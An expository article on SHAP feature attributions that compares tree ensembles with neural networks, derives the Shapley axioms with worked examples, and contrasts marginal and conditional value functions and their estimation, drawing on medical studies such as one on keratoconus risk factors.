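# Comparing SHAP Feature Importance Across Tree Ensembles and Neural Networks

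## SHAP values, model families and the claims a ranking can make

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a machine-learning model's prediction and its average prediction, and divides it among the features, or input variables. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. The method is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which splits the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. If a model prices a house at 40,000 euros above its average prediction, SHAP might assign +30,000 to floor area, +15,000 to the neighbourhood and −5,000 to the state of the roof.

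Averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows of data gives one number per feature, and sorting those numbers gives a ranking. Such rankings are common in medical research. The review *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* calls SHAP by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical and oncology literature. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, 64 studies reported an explanation method. SHAP was the most common, and the usual result was a ranking of features for the whole dataset.

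Researchers often fit several different kinds of model to one table, rank the features of each, and compare the lists. Du, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and risk-factor analysis for individuals at high risk for keratoconus*, did this for keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges forward. Their data covered 711 people seen at a Beijing eye clinic, 275 with keratoconus and the rest short-sighted candidates for refractive surgery. They fitted seven models to 24 variables about habits and background, and computed SHAP values for the best three: a neural network, a random forest and a set of boosted trees. How hard a person rubs their eyes ranked first in all three. Sex, body-mass index and childhood residence were in the top ten for all three. Du and colleagues took this consistency as a reason for confidence in the findings.

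The lists differ further down. A conventional one-variable-at-a-time regression had picked out 12 features. Nine of them appeared in the forest's top ten, seven in the boosted trees' and only four in the network's. The models performed about equally well. Their AUROC (the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random person without it) was 0.774 for the forest, 0.764 for the boosted trees and 0.790 for the network, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) instead combines the rankings from a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees into one consensus ranking.

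Agreement of this kind could be evidence about eyes, or only about three models fitted to the same 711 people. Which it is depends on what a SHAP value is and how the models work.

### Tree ensembles and neural networks

A model family is a class of models with a common form. Models in the tree family are built from decision trees. A decision tree sends a row of data through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature (is body-mass index above 24?), until the row reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted number. During training, an algorithm chooses the question at each branch that best separates the outcomes. A single tree is a crude model, so ensembles combine many. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random resample of the rows, and averages their outputs. Boosting grows trees in sequence, with each new tree predicting the errors left by the earlier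 ones, and sums their outputs to make the final prediction (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*). XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for boosting. Du and colleagues suggest that averaging spreads importance over many features, while boosting concentrates it on the features that reduce the remaining error. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

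A feed-forward neural network passes the features through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and puts the total through a fixed non-linear function. The results become the inputs to the next layer. The non-linear functions allow a network with enough neurons to approximate any continuous function; without them, the network would be a linear model. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. The keratoconus network had 24 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons and a single output, for a total of roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers, which were fitted to about 570 training patients and some additional synthetic ones.

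A tree ensemble's output is constant between split thresholds, and a feature on which no tree splits has exactly zero effect. A neural network's output changes continuously, and almost every feature has some influence on it because each one feeds every neuron in the first layer. Two such models can agree closely on the rows in the dataset and still disagree on combinations of values between or outside those rows. SHAP evaluates a model with some feature values replaced, so these disagreements can affect the feature ranking even when they don't affect measured accuracy.

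Accuracy does not settle which model family to trust either. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that boosted trees outperformed both neural networks and linear models on all three of its medical datasets, but in the keratoconus study the neural network performed slightly better. Researchers who do not know in advance which family will suit their tabular data have good reason to try several.

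### The Shapley formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every coalition S, that is, to every subset of the players. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what player i adds by joining coalition S. Suppose the players walk into a room one at a time in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's worth. The fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S are already inside when i arrives. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution on arrival, over all n! orders.

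To apply this to a model, we treat the features as the players and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. The rule that supplies v(S) is called the value function. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the absent features have to be filled in, usually with values from other rows of data, and there is more than one defensible way to do this. v is the average prediction when no feature is known and the actual prediction when all are known.

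The formula rests on four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) states in terms of v. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, which for SHAP is the prediction minus the average prediction. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players i and j if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. The null player axiom (also called dummy) gives zero to any player who never changes a coalition's worth by joining it. Additivity requires that if a game v is the sum of games u and w, each player's share in v is the sum of their shares in u and w. For a model that is a sum of trees, one could therefore explain each tree separately and add up the results.

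Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Lloyd Shapley proved this in the early 1950s from three axioms. His version, set out in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, combines efficiency and the null player into one. Uniqueness requires the whole set. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which also counts three axioms, points out that for any two of them, some other rule satisfies both but not the third. How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on how much one wants each axiom, and additivity has the least obvious appeal as a matter of fairness.

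In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other axioms with strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, that player's share must be at least as large in the first game. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. SHAP is based on this version.

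### What Lundberg and Lee added

The Shapley value was used in statistics well before SHAP, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes. An early use divided a linear regression's goodness of fit among its predictors, which required refitting the regression on every subset of them. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague applied the Shapley value to single predictions rather than whole datasets, still with retraining. By 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had a sampling method that worked on one fixed model. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick independently developed nearly the same method, which they called Quantitative Input Influence.

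The same year, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, proposed what they then called expectation Shapley values. Their full statement, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), treats an explanation as a small model in its own right. It defines a class of explanations, called additive feature attribution methods, that approximate a prediction by adding a constant and one number for each feature present. It shows that six existing methods belong to this class, including three that already used Shapley's formula. The other three are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a neural network.

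Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency, which is Young's monotonicity applied to models, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. They concluded that the Shapley value is the only method in the class with all three properties, and they called the resulting values SHAP values when v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S. They also supplied algorithms for estimating these values, including one that works on any model.

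The proof that SHAP values are unique needs symmetry as an assumption. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the other properties imply it, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed with a small counterexample that they do not. One example is a model that multiplies three variables, all equal to 1 in the case being explained but each almost always 0 in the data. A rule that adds the variables in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes gives almost all the credit to the last, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. The fixed-order rule still satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another counterexample and a full proof that includes symmetry. Adding symmetry doesn't change the numbers that SHAP software prints, but anyone who justifies SHAP by its uniqueness must also consider symmetry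 desirable.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP's division of credit matches human intuition. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, then asked people to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods. This gives some support to the axioms as an account of fair credit, but the experiment covered only two very simple set-ups and reported the most common answer for each, from 30 people in one and 52 in the other.

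Work on trees made SHAP fast enough for everyday rankings. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that a feature's score on popular importance measures for tree ensembles could fall when someone changed the model to rely on it more. It proposed SHAP values as the remedy, along with the summary plots now familiar from medical papers. The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues described TreeExplainer, which computes exact values for trees in polynomial time; for models in general, the exact computation is NP-hard. TreeExplainer made it practical to explain every prediction in a dataset and combine thousands of individual explanations into a global picture of the model. Van Batenburg counted more than 29,000 citations of the 2017 paper as of October 2025.

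### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and its output is f = 3a + 2b + 4ab. The last term is an interaction, which adds 4 only when both features are 1. Suppose also that a and b are independent and that each equals 1 half the time. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that the main ways of filling in an absent feature give the same answer when features are independent, so the choice among them doesn't affect this example.

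For the input (1, 1), the four coalition values are the expected outputs given the known features. With neither feature known, the value is 3 × ½ + 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 3.5. With only a = 1 known, it is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. With only b = 1 known, it is 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 5.5. With both known, it is the actual output, 9.

The two features can be added in either order. If a is added first, it contributes 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and b then contributes 9 − 6 = 3. If b is added first, it contributes 5.5 − 3.5 = 2, and a then contributes 9 − 5.5 = 3.5. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 3.0 for a and 2.5 for b, which sum to 5.5, the difference between the prediction of 9 and the average of 3.5. Averaging keeps the ranking from depending on an arbitrary choice of order. If a were always added first, b would rank higher, 3 to 2.5.

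The same steps for the other inputs give this table.

| Input (a, b) | Output f | f minus average | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

Feature a equals 1 in both of the top rows, but its SHAP value is 3.0 in one and 2.0 in the other. Because a and b interact, knowing that a is 1 raises the prediction more when b is also 1. A SHAP value therefore describes a feature's contribution in one particular row rather than a fixed effect across all rows.

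To rank the features, we need one number for each. The usual choice is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average over the rows after dropping the signs. With the signs kept, both features would average zero, since each of the last two columns sums to zero. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance as this mean absolute value. The plot shows at most ten bars by default, which may be one reason so many papers report a top ten. Here a scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2.5 and b scores (2.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 2.0, so a ranks first.

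### What the axioms secure and what they leave open

The Shapley axioms govern how one output of one model is divided among its features. For a given game v, the shares sum to the total being divided, features that play interchangeable roles in v get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets none. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and is also additive, meaning that a feature's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of its shares in each. These guarantees are useful to a lender who has to explain a refused loan or an engineer looking for the input that caused a wrong prediction.

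Shapley's axioms determine how to divide credit only after a value function v has been chosen. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) argues that choosing v requires further axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and say that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the result still rules out many divisions for any given v. Their underlying complaint is sound, though. The null player axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes v, but under some value functions a feature the model ignores can change v and so receive credit.

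How to treat interactions is also a matter of taste. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a game in which a coalition is worth nothing unless it includes all d players. Each feature then gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d, regardless of the feature's own value. An equal split is right when every feature is indispensable, but d identical numbers don't help someone decide which input to change. The paper argues that Shapley values suit additive models, where they match the common intuition that a bigger coefficient means a more important variable, and that they become less informative as a model departs from that form. Boosted trees and neural networks are popular largely because they can model non-additive relationships.

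The axioms apply to each row separately, and none of them requires a global summary to combine rows by taking the mean absolute value. Efficiency no longer holds after this averaging. In the worked example, the two importances sum to 4.5, but the average absolute gap between prediction and mean prediction is only 2.75, because a and b have opposite signs in two of the rows. The ranking also depends on which rows are explained. If the model and its coalition values stay the same, but 70% of the explained rows are (1, 0) and the other three inputs make up 10% each, feature b scores 2.3 and a scores 2.2, which reverses the order. Summaries other than the mean absolute value can also produce different orders.

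SHAP calculates its values from a model and rows of inputs. It doesn't use the actual outcomes, so whether the model's predictions are right makes no difference to the calculation. Boosted trees fitted to a column of coin tosses would still have SHAP values that satisfy every axiom and rank the features.

### Four claims

A researcher who writes that eye rubbing "ranks first" may have any of several things in mind:

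1. This fitted model uses the feature.
2. Accurate models in general use the feature.
3. The feature carries information about the outcome.
4. The feature causes the outcome, so that changing it would change the outcome.

These claims are listed from most modest to most ambitious, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the more modest ones. For example, an accurate model may not use a true cause if a later measurement already contains all the information it would add. Each claim still needs evidence that the earlier ones do not, and SHAP values bear most directly on the first.

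*Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* describes SHAP importance as contribution within the fitted models and warns against reading it as causality. The NT-proBNP/LVEF ratio ranked first in both of its boosted-tree models, but a model's use of a feature can be a quirk of that model. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by simulating an outcome that depended only on age and body-mass index, then making the relationship with body-mass index increasingly nonlinear. A linear model could not fit the curve and began to put weight on features that had no part in generating the outcome, even at degrees of nonlinearity where it was still as accurate as boosted trees. A correct attribution for that linear model would report those features as important because the model uses them.

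Comparing model families is therefore appealing. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of thyroid nodules, a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees all had the same six predictors at the top, though the paper calls this agreement descriptive. Models can agree on the top features and still rank the others very differently. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* reports the same top three features in three tree-based models, but a measure of cell texture ranked 4th in XGBoost, 12th in the random forest and 6th in LightGBM. Lin and Fukuyama found a similar pattern across families in data on Alzheimer's disease. A single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network, with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.93, all ranked the same clinical dementia score first but differed on the features below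 it. Part of that difference may come from the data, because the network could not handle missing values and so used only 737 of the 2,422 patients. The three models are also a small sample of those that would predict about as well.

SHAP has been used from the start to make claims about the information in the outcome. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a model of 2,000 boosted trees that predicted whether an American earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Marital status was the strongest predictor, and they suggested that many people in the census data had reported joint incomes. This is a reasonable guess and useful for cleaning the data, but it is based on one model, and confirming how people filled in the form would require checking the census itself. *Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Predicting Reported Antibiotic Treatment* ranks predictors by SHAP and by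 the accuracy lost when each one is shuffled, but does not treat either ranking as evidence of statistical significance, an independent association or a cause.

Causal readings of SHAP values tend to come from word choice. *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* describes a negative SHAP value as a "risk-reducing (protective) effect", but the value means only that the feature lowered the model's output for one person. Lin and Fukuyama found two clusters of Alzheimer's patients, one whose predictions depended more on the dementia score and one whose predictions depended more on a short test of mental state. They suggested, only as a hypothesis, that treatments aimed at the abilities each instrument measures would work better in the matching cluster. But both instruments measure how impaired a patient already is, so a model's reliance on one over the other doesn't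 indicate which treatment would work better.

In the abstract of the keratoconus study, Du and colleagues mention early lifestyle interventions, which would help only if habits such as eye rubbing contribute to the disease. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they describe their factors as associations and note that patients themselves reported how hard they rub their eyes, possibly more readily after a diagnosis. All three models learned from these answers, so a bias in them could put eye rubbing at the top of all three rankings.

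## Choosing how absent features are filled in

To value a coalition, SHAP fills in the absent features many times and averages the model's predictions. The two main methods, marginal and conditional SHAP, differ in where the fill-in values come from.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Suppose the person is 14 and only the age is known. Marginal SHAP draws the licence status from everyone in the background data, so the model makes predictions for many 14-year-olds with licences. Conditional SHAP draws it only from other 14-year-olds, none of whom has a licence.

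In symbols, let x be the row to explain, S the set of known features, and X a random row of data, with S̄ marking the absent features. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal function keeps the absent features' dependence on one another but drops any dependence on the known features. It equals the conditional function when the known and absent features are independent.

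Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, but their general-purpose algorithm computes the marginal one, which they treated as an approximation. Marginal values are much easier to compute, and most software still produces them, according to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing a package built for conditional SHAP. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the standard program for tree ensembles, also default to the marginal function. A study that reports "SHAP values" without further detail therefore probably used marginal ones, though an older "path-dependent" option in TreeSHAP computes a third kind of value.

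Many papers call marginal SHAP "interventional", a name that is easy to misread. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value rather than observing it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model, and applies the idea of intervention to those numbers. Entering a different body-mass index may change the output, but it doesn't change the other inputs, so the marginal function averages over their usual distribution. This argument neither requires nor provides knowledge of how weight, age and disease affect one another, so a large interventional SHAP value for body-mass index is not evidence that losing weight would change anyone's risk.

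### Three models and one row

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. The row to explain is (1, 1). The first model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Its average prediction is 0 and its prediction for this row is 1, so the SHAP values of the two features must sum to 1.

When x₁ is known, the model outputs 1 under either method. The methods differ when only x₂ is known. Marginal SHAP fills in x₁ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0, so v({2}) = 0. Conditional SHAP fills in x₁ from rows where x₂ = 1, in which x₁ averages 0.9, so v({2}) = 0.9.

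Under marginal SHAP, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0 whichever feature comes first, so the SHAP values are (1, 0). Under conditional SHAP, the contributions depend on the order. If x₁ comes first, it contributes 1 and x₂ adds 0. If x₂ comes first, it contributes 0.9 and x₁ adds 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a value of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and x₂ a value of (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45.

The second model, g = x₂, is f with the two features swapped. The third, h = (x₁ + x₂)/2, uses both features equally. Knowing either feature alone gives h a value of 0.5 under the marginal function and 0.95 under the conditional one, and the two features get equal credit in both cases.

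| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Marginal SHAP (x₁, x₂) | Conditional SHAP (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| g = x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

On real rows the three models make similar predictions. The root-mean-square gap between f and g is 0.45, for outputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between either of them and h is 0.22. If the correlation were 0.99, the gap between f and g would shrink to 0.14. Marginal SHAP would still give (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other, while conditional SHAP would give (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505).

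Conditional SHAP brings the values together, but it doesn't make the rankings agree. Rozenfeld derives a formula for any linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two standardised features and correlation ρ:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. For f, this gives φ₁ = x₁ − 0.45x₂ and φ₂ = 0.45x₂. Over the dataset, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. For g, these two values are swapped. The top feature differs between f and g under both methods, but the gap between the two features is much smaller under conditional SHAP, which a researcher who compared only ranks would miss.

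### Where the model has to be evaluated

To explain the row (1, 1) with only x₁ known, marginal SHAP draws x₂ from its full distribution, so half the artificial rows combine x₁ = 1 with a negative x₂. Only about 2% of real rows with x₁ = 1 have a negative x₂, so most of these artificial combinations are off-distribution. We know how f, g and h behave on such inputs because we wrote their formulas, but the training data barely constrain how a fitted model behaves on them. A tree ensemble, whose output stays flat beyond its last split, may therefore respond very differently from a neural network to the same artificial row.

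In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved that the typical difference between two models' conditional SHAP values, over all features together, can't exceed the typical difference between their predictions on the data. For f and g, the typical difference is 0.34 for conditional SHAP values, 0.45 for predictions and 1.41 for marginal SHAP values. They also proved that, for some kinds of dependence between features, the difference in marginal values can exceed any fixed multiple of the difference in predictions.

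One of their examples uses two features that are near-copies of a common signal. Suppose each copy has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is 10(x₁ − x₂). The signal cancels, so the output has a standard deviation of only 0.14. But the marginal SHAP values are 10x₁ and −10x₂, so each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 8. A global ranking would put both features far ahead of others that affect the predictions much more. Ordinary linear regression often produces large opposing coefficients like these when two predictors are nearly identical.

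Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, produced a similar effect in a neural network. They trained the network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex input. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while its conditional SHAP values stayed close to the original's.

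Conditional SHAP avoids off-distribution inputs, but it gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. They left body-mass index out of the model but included it in the list of features to explain. Because body-mass index is correlated with the features in the model, conditional SHAP gave it part of the credit, which reduced the other features' shares. Conditional SHAP values therefore depend on which features are listed, and a comparison between models is fair only if they all use the same list.

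The theorem by Miroshnikov and colleagues implies that two models with nearly the same predictions must have similar conditional SHAP values, so finding that these values agree adds little to finding that the predictions match. Marginal SHAP values can differ even when the predictions nearly match, but any agreement between them is partly about inputs that never occur.

### The case for each value function

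Janzing and colleagues reject conditional SHAP because it credits irrelevant inputs. In their example, the model is f = x₁ and two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly between them, even though changing x₂ alone could never change the output. Shapley's null player axiom allows this because it applies to the value function v, not to the model. Someone who wants to know what a model uses will want the axiom to hold for the model's inputs too, as it does under marginal SHAP. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's software correct despite the wrong definition behind it, and think it was a mistake to try to improve the software with better conditional estimates.

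*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) kept the original definition, which uses the conditional expectation of the model's prediction given the features in S, and set out to estimate it properly. The conditional expectation is the best guess, in terms of squared error, at the prediction for someone who knows only those features, so it is a natural interpretation of "known". Features in observational data are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues argued that assuming they are can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Jullum and colleagues add that a model's output for an implausible combination of values has little practical relevance.

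Both sides ran experiments, but each used a benchmark based on its own answer to the question in dispute, so the results settle less than they seem to. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models and compared SHAP values with each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal values came closer, but for a linear model that product is itself the formula for marginal SHAP. Aas and colleagues compared their estimates with "true" Shapley values in simulated data, and they defined the true values with the conditional function.

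An experiment by Frye and colleagues tests explanations against a more independent standard. They simulated rows with 20 features that normally rise and fall together, and made 1% of the rows outliers by flipping the first five features. A model called an isolation forest detected the outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five largest SHAP values to the five flipped features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP fills in absent features at random, which also breaks the normal pattern, so it was comparing real outliers with artificial ones. It accurately described how the forest responds to those artificial rows, but that is of little use to someone asking why a row was flagged.

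Adversarial models are a harder problem for marginal SHAP. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack in which a model relies entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for every realistic input but behaves differently elsewhere. Marginal SHAP can then give race no credit, which is misleading even as an account of the model, since the model does use race. The paper proposes keeping the interventional approach but restricting it to the region where data lie. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* also seeks a compromise between on- and off-manifold methods, and notes that misleading explanations can arise without an attack. If an image classifier tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog", blacking out absent pixels will distort the explanation of any picture of a dog.

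Rozenfeld defends marginal SHAP by arguing that its faults come from sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better data or models can at least reduce, while conditional SHAP is flawed in principle. For two features, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional value equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which x₁ affects x₂ and one in which x₂ affects x₁. Conditional SHAP would therefore treat a correlation as causation in both directions.

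This is a good reason not to read conditional values causally, but people can defend these values without reading them that way. Frye and colleagues describe them as measuring dependence on the information in a feature, and correlated features do carry information about each other. The distinction between practical faults and faults of principle is also little reassurance to anyone comparing model families, because one of the biggest differences between trees and networks is how they extrapolate.

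### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think both sides are right, but about different questions. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and suited to learning how a particular model works, and conditional SHAP as "true to the data" and suited to using a model to learn about the world.

Their first case is a bank that scores loan applications. They fitted a logistic regression to data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. This had to happen, as they more or less acknowledge, because in a linear model a marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its mean. The experiment illustrates what marginal SHAP measures, but it doesn't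 show that an applicant could make those changes.

In the second case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, at every position in the list. But marginal SHAP worked about equally well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. The marginal calculation took seconds, whereas the conditional one took six hours. Changing the model can therefore provide some of the benefit of changing the value function.

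*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) disputes the label "true to the data", because conditional SHAP still relies on the fitted model and so misses any pattern the model missed. This objection seems right. Frye and colleagues showed that conditional values describe how the features predict the outcome in the limit of an optimal model. In a test with ten binary features, their conditional values for a random forest closely matched the average gains in accuracy from retraining the forest on every subset of features. Neither result guarantees that a mediocre model's conditional values will reflect the data this well.

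Michiels and colleagues also illustrate why one number can't serve every purpose, using a court's model that predicts reoffending only from a person's criminal record, which is correlated with race. They say the explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues, however, think the credit conditional SHAP would give to race could help detect that the model depends on it indirectly. It is reasonable to want to know both whether changing the race input would change the output and whether the output carries information about race.

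They propose reporting both by splitting each conditional SHAP value in two. One part is the effect of setting the feature while the absent features stay as they were. The other is the effect of what its value implies about the absent ones. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the 0.55 for x₁ comes entirely from the first part and the 0.45 for x₂ entirely from the second, so x₂ gets credit only through its correlation with x₁. The split can't show whether that correlation is causal, which would take a causal version of SHAP and knowledge of how the features affect one another.

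### Estimating conditional SHAP

Marginal SHAP needs only a sample of rows. Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every coalition. Outside simulations, this distribution is unknown and has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate directly affect the SHAP values.

One approach is to generate plausible values for the absent features and average the model's predictions. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to generate them. The simplest assumes that all features follow a joint normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have exact formulas. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. A third method doesn't assume normality, but gives every training row a weight that falls with its distance from the known values and averages over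 the heavily weighted rows.

The third method requires choosing how fast the weights fall. If they fall quickly, the average rests on a few very similar rows and is noisy. If they fall slowly, it includes rows that aren't similar, which biases the result towards marginal SHAP, and equal weights give marginal SHAP itself. The method also breaks down as more features become known, because few rows match on all of them. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of patients in the keratoconus study. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest using weighted rows for small coalitions and a normal distribution or copula for larger ones.

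The other approach estimates the conditional expectation by regression. This expectation is the function of the known features that predicts the model's output with the least squared error, so one can train a second model to predict the first model's output from those features alone. The most accurate version trains a separate regression for each coalition. The 24 features of the keratoconus study form almost 17 million coalitions, so in practice software uses a sample of them.

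Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a way to make this faster. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and able to make predictions on a new table without further training. They scored each method by the squared gap between the model's actual prediction and the estimated value of each coalition, so lower is better. On a dataset of measurements of abalone, a shellfish, which are very highly correlated, treating the features as independent scored 9.14. The best earlier method scored 1.18 in about 12 hours, and TabPFN scored about 1.14 in four minutes, though on different hardware. On a census dataset with 14 features, TabPFN needed up to three days to explain 162 rows, while a slightly more accurate tree-based method needed 35.

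TabPFN did best when the model being explained was smooth. For a random forest fitted to data on wine, it scored between 0.129 and 0.145, while treating the features as independent scored 0.145 and a random forest regression scored 0.071. Olsen and Christensen repeat earlier advice to choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained. But a researcher who uses one estimator for both a neural network and a tree ensemble will probably estimate one more accurately than the other, and one who uses two estimators adds another difference to the comparison. Either way, some of the disagreement between the rankings could come from the estimation. Reporting the estimation score for each model and repeating the analysis with a second estimator would give some idea of how much.

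Estimates of conditional importance also have sampling error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that existing packages for conditional importance don't provide confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage, and develops a method that does. The method applies to a global measure that divides a model's predictive performance among its features, so it doesn't directly give intervals for mean absolute SHAP.

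### How much the choice changes a ranking

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared marginal rankings with conditional ones that filled in values from similar rows. It measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0.5 when a quarter of all feature pairs are in the opposite order. For random forests, τ ranged from 0.47–0.58 on Californian house prices to 0.80–0.82 on insurance data. The biggest changes involved strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. These figures are a rough guide because they come from only 20 explained rows per dataset, and the conditional method took account of just the two features most correlated with the one in question.

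A simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows the same thing with global importances. Four variables together explained 88% of the variation in an outcome. Under the marginal function, variable D accounted for 66 percentage points, while G and C₁ tied at 11. Under the conditional function, D fell to 50 and G rose to 25 because the two are correlated, while C₁ stayed at 11.

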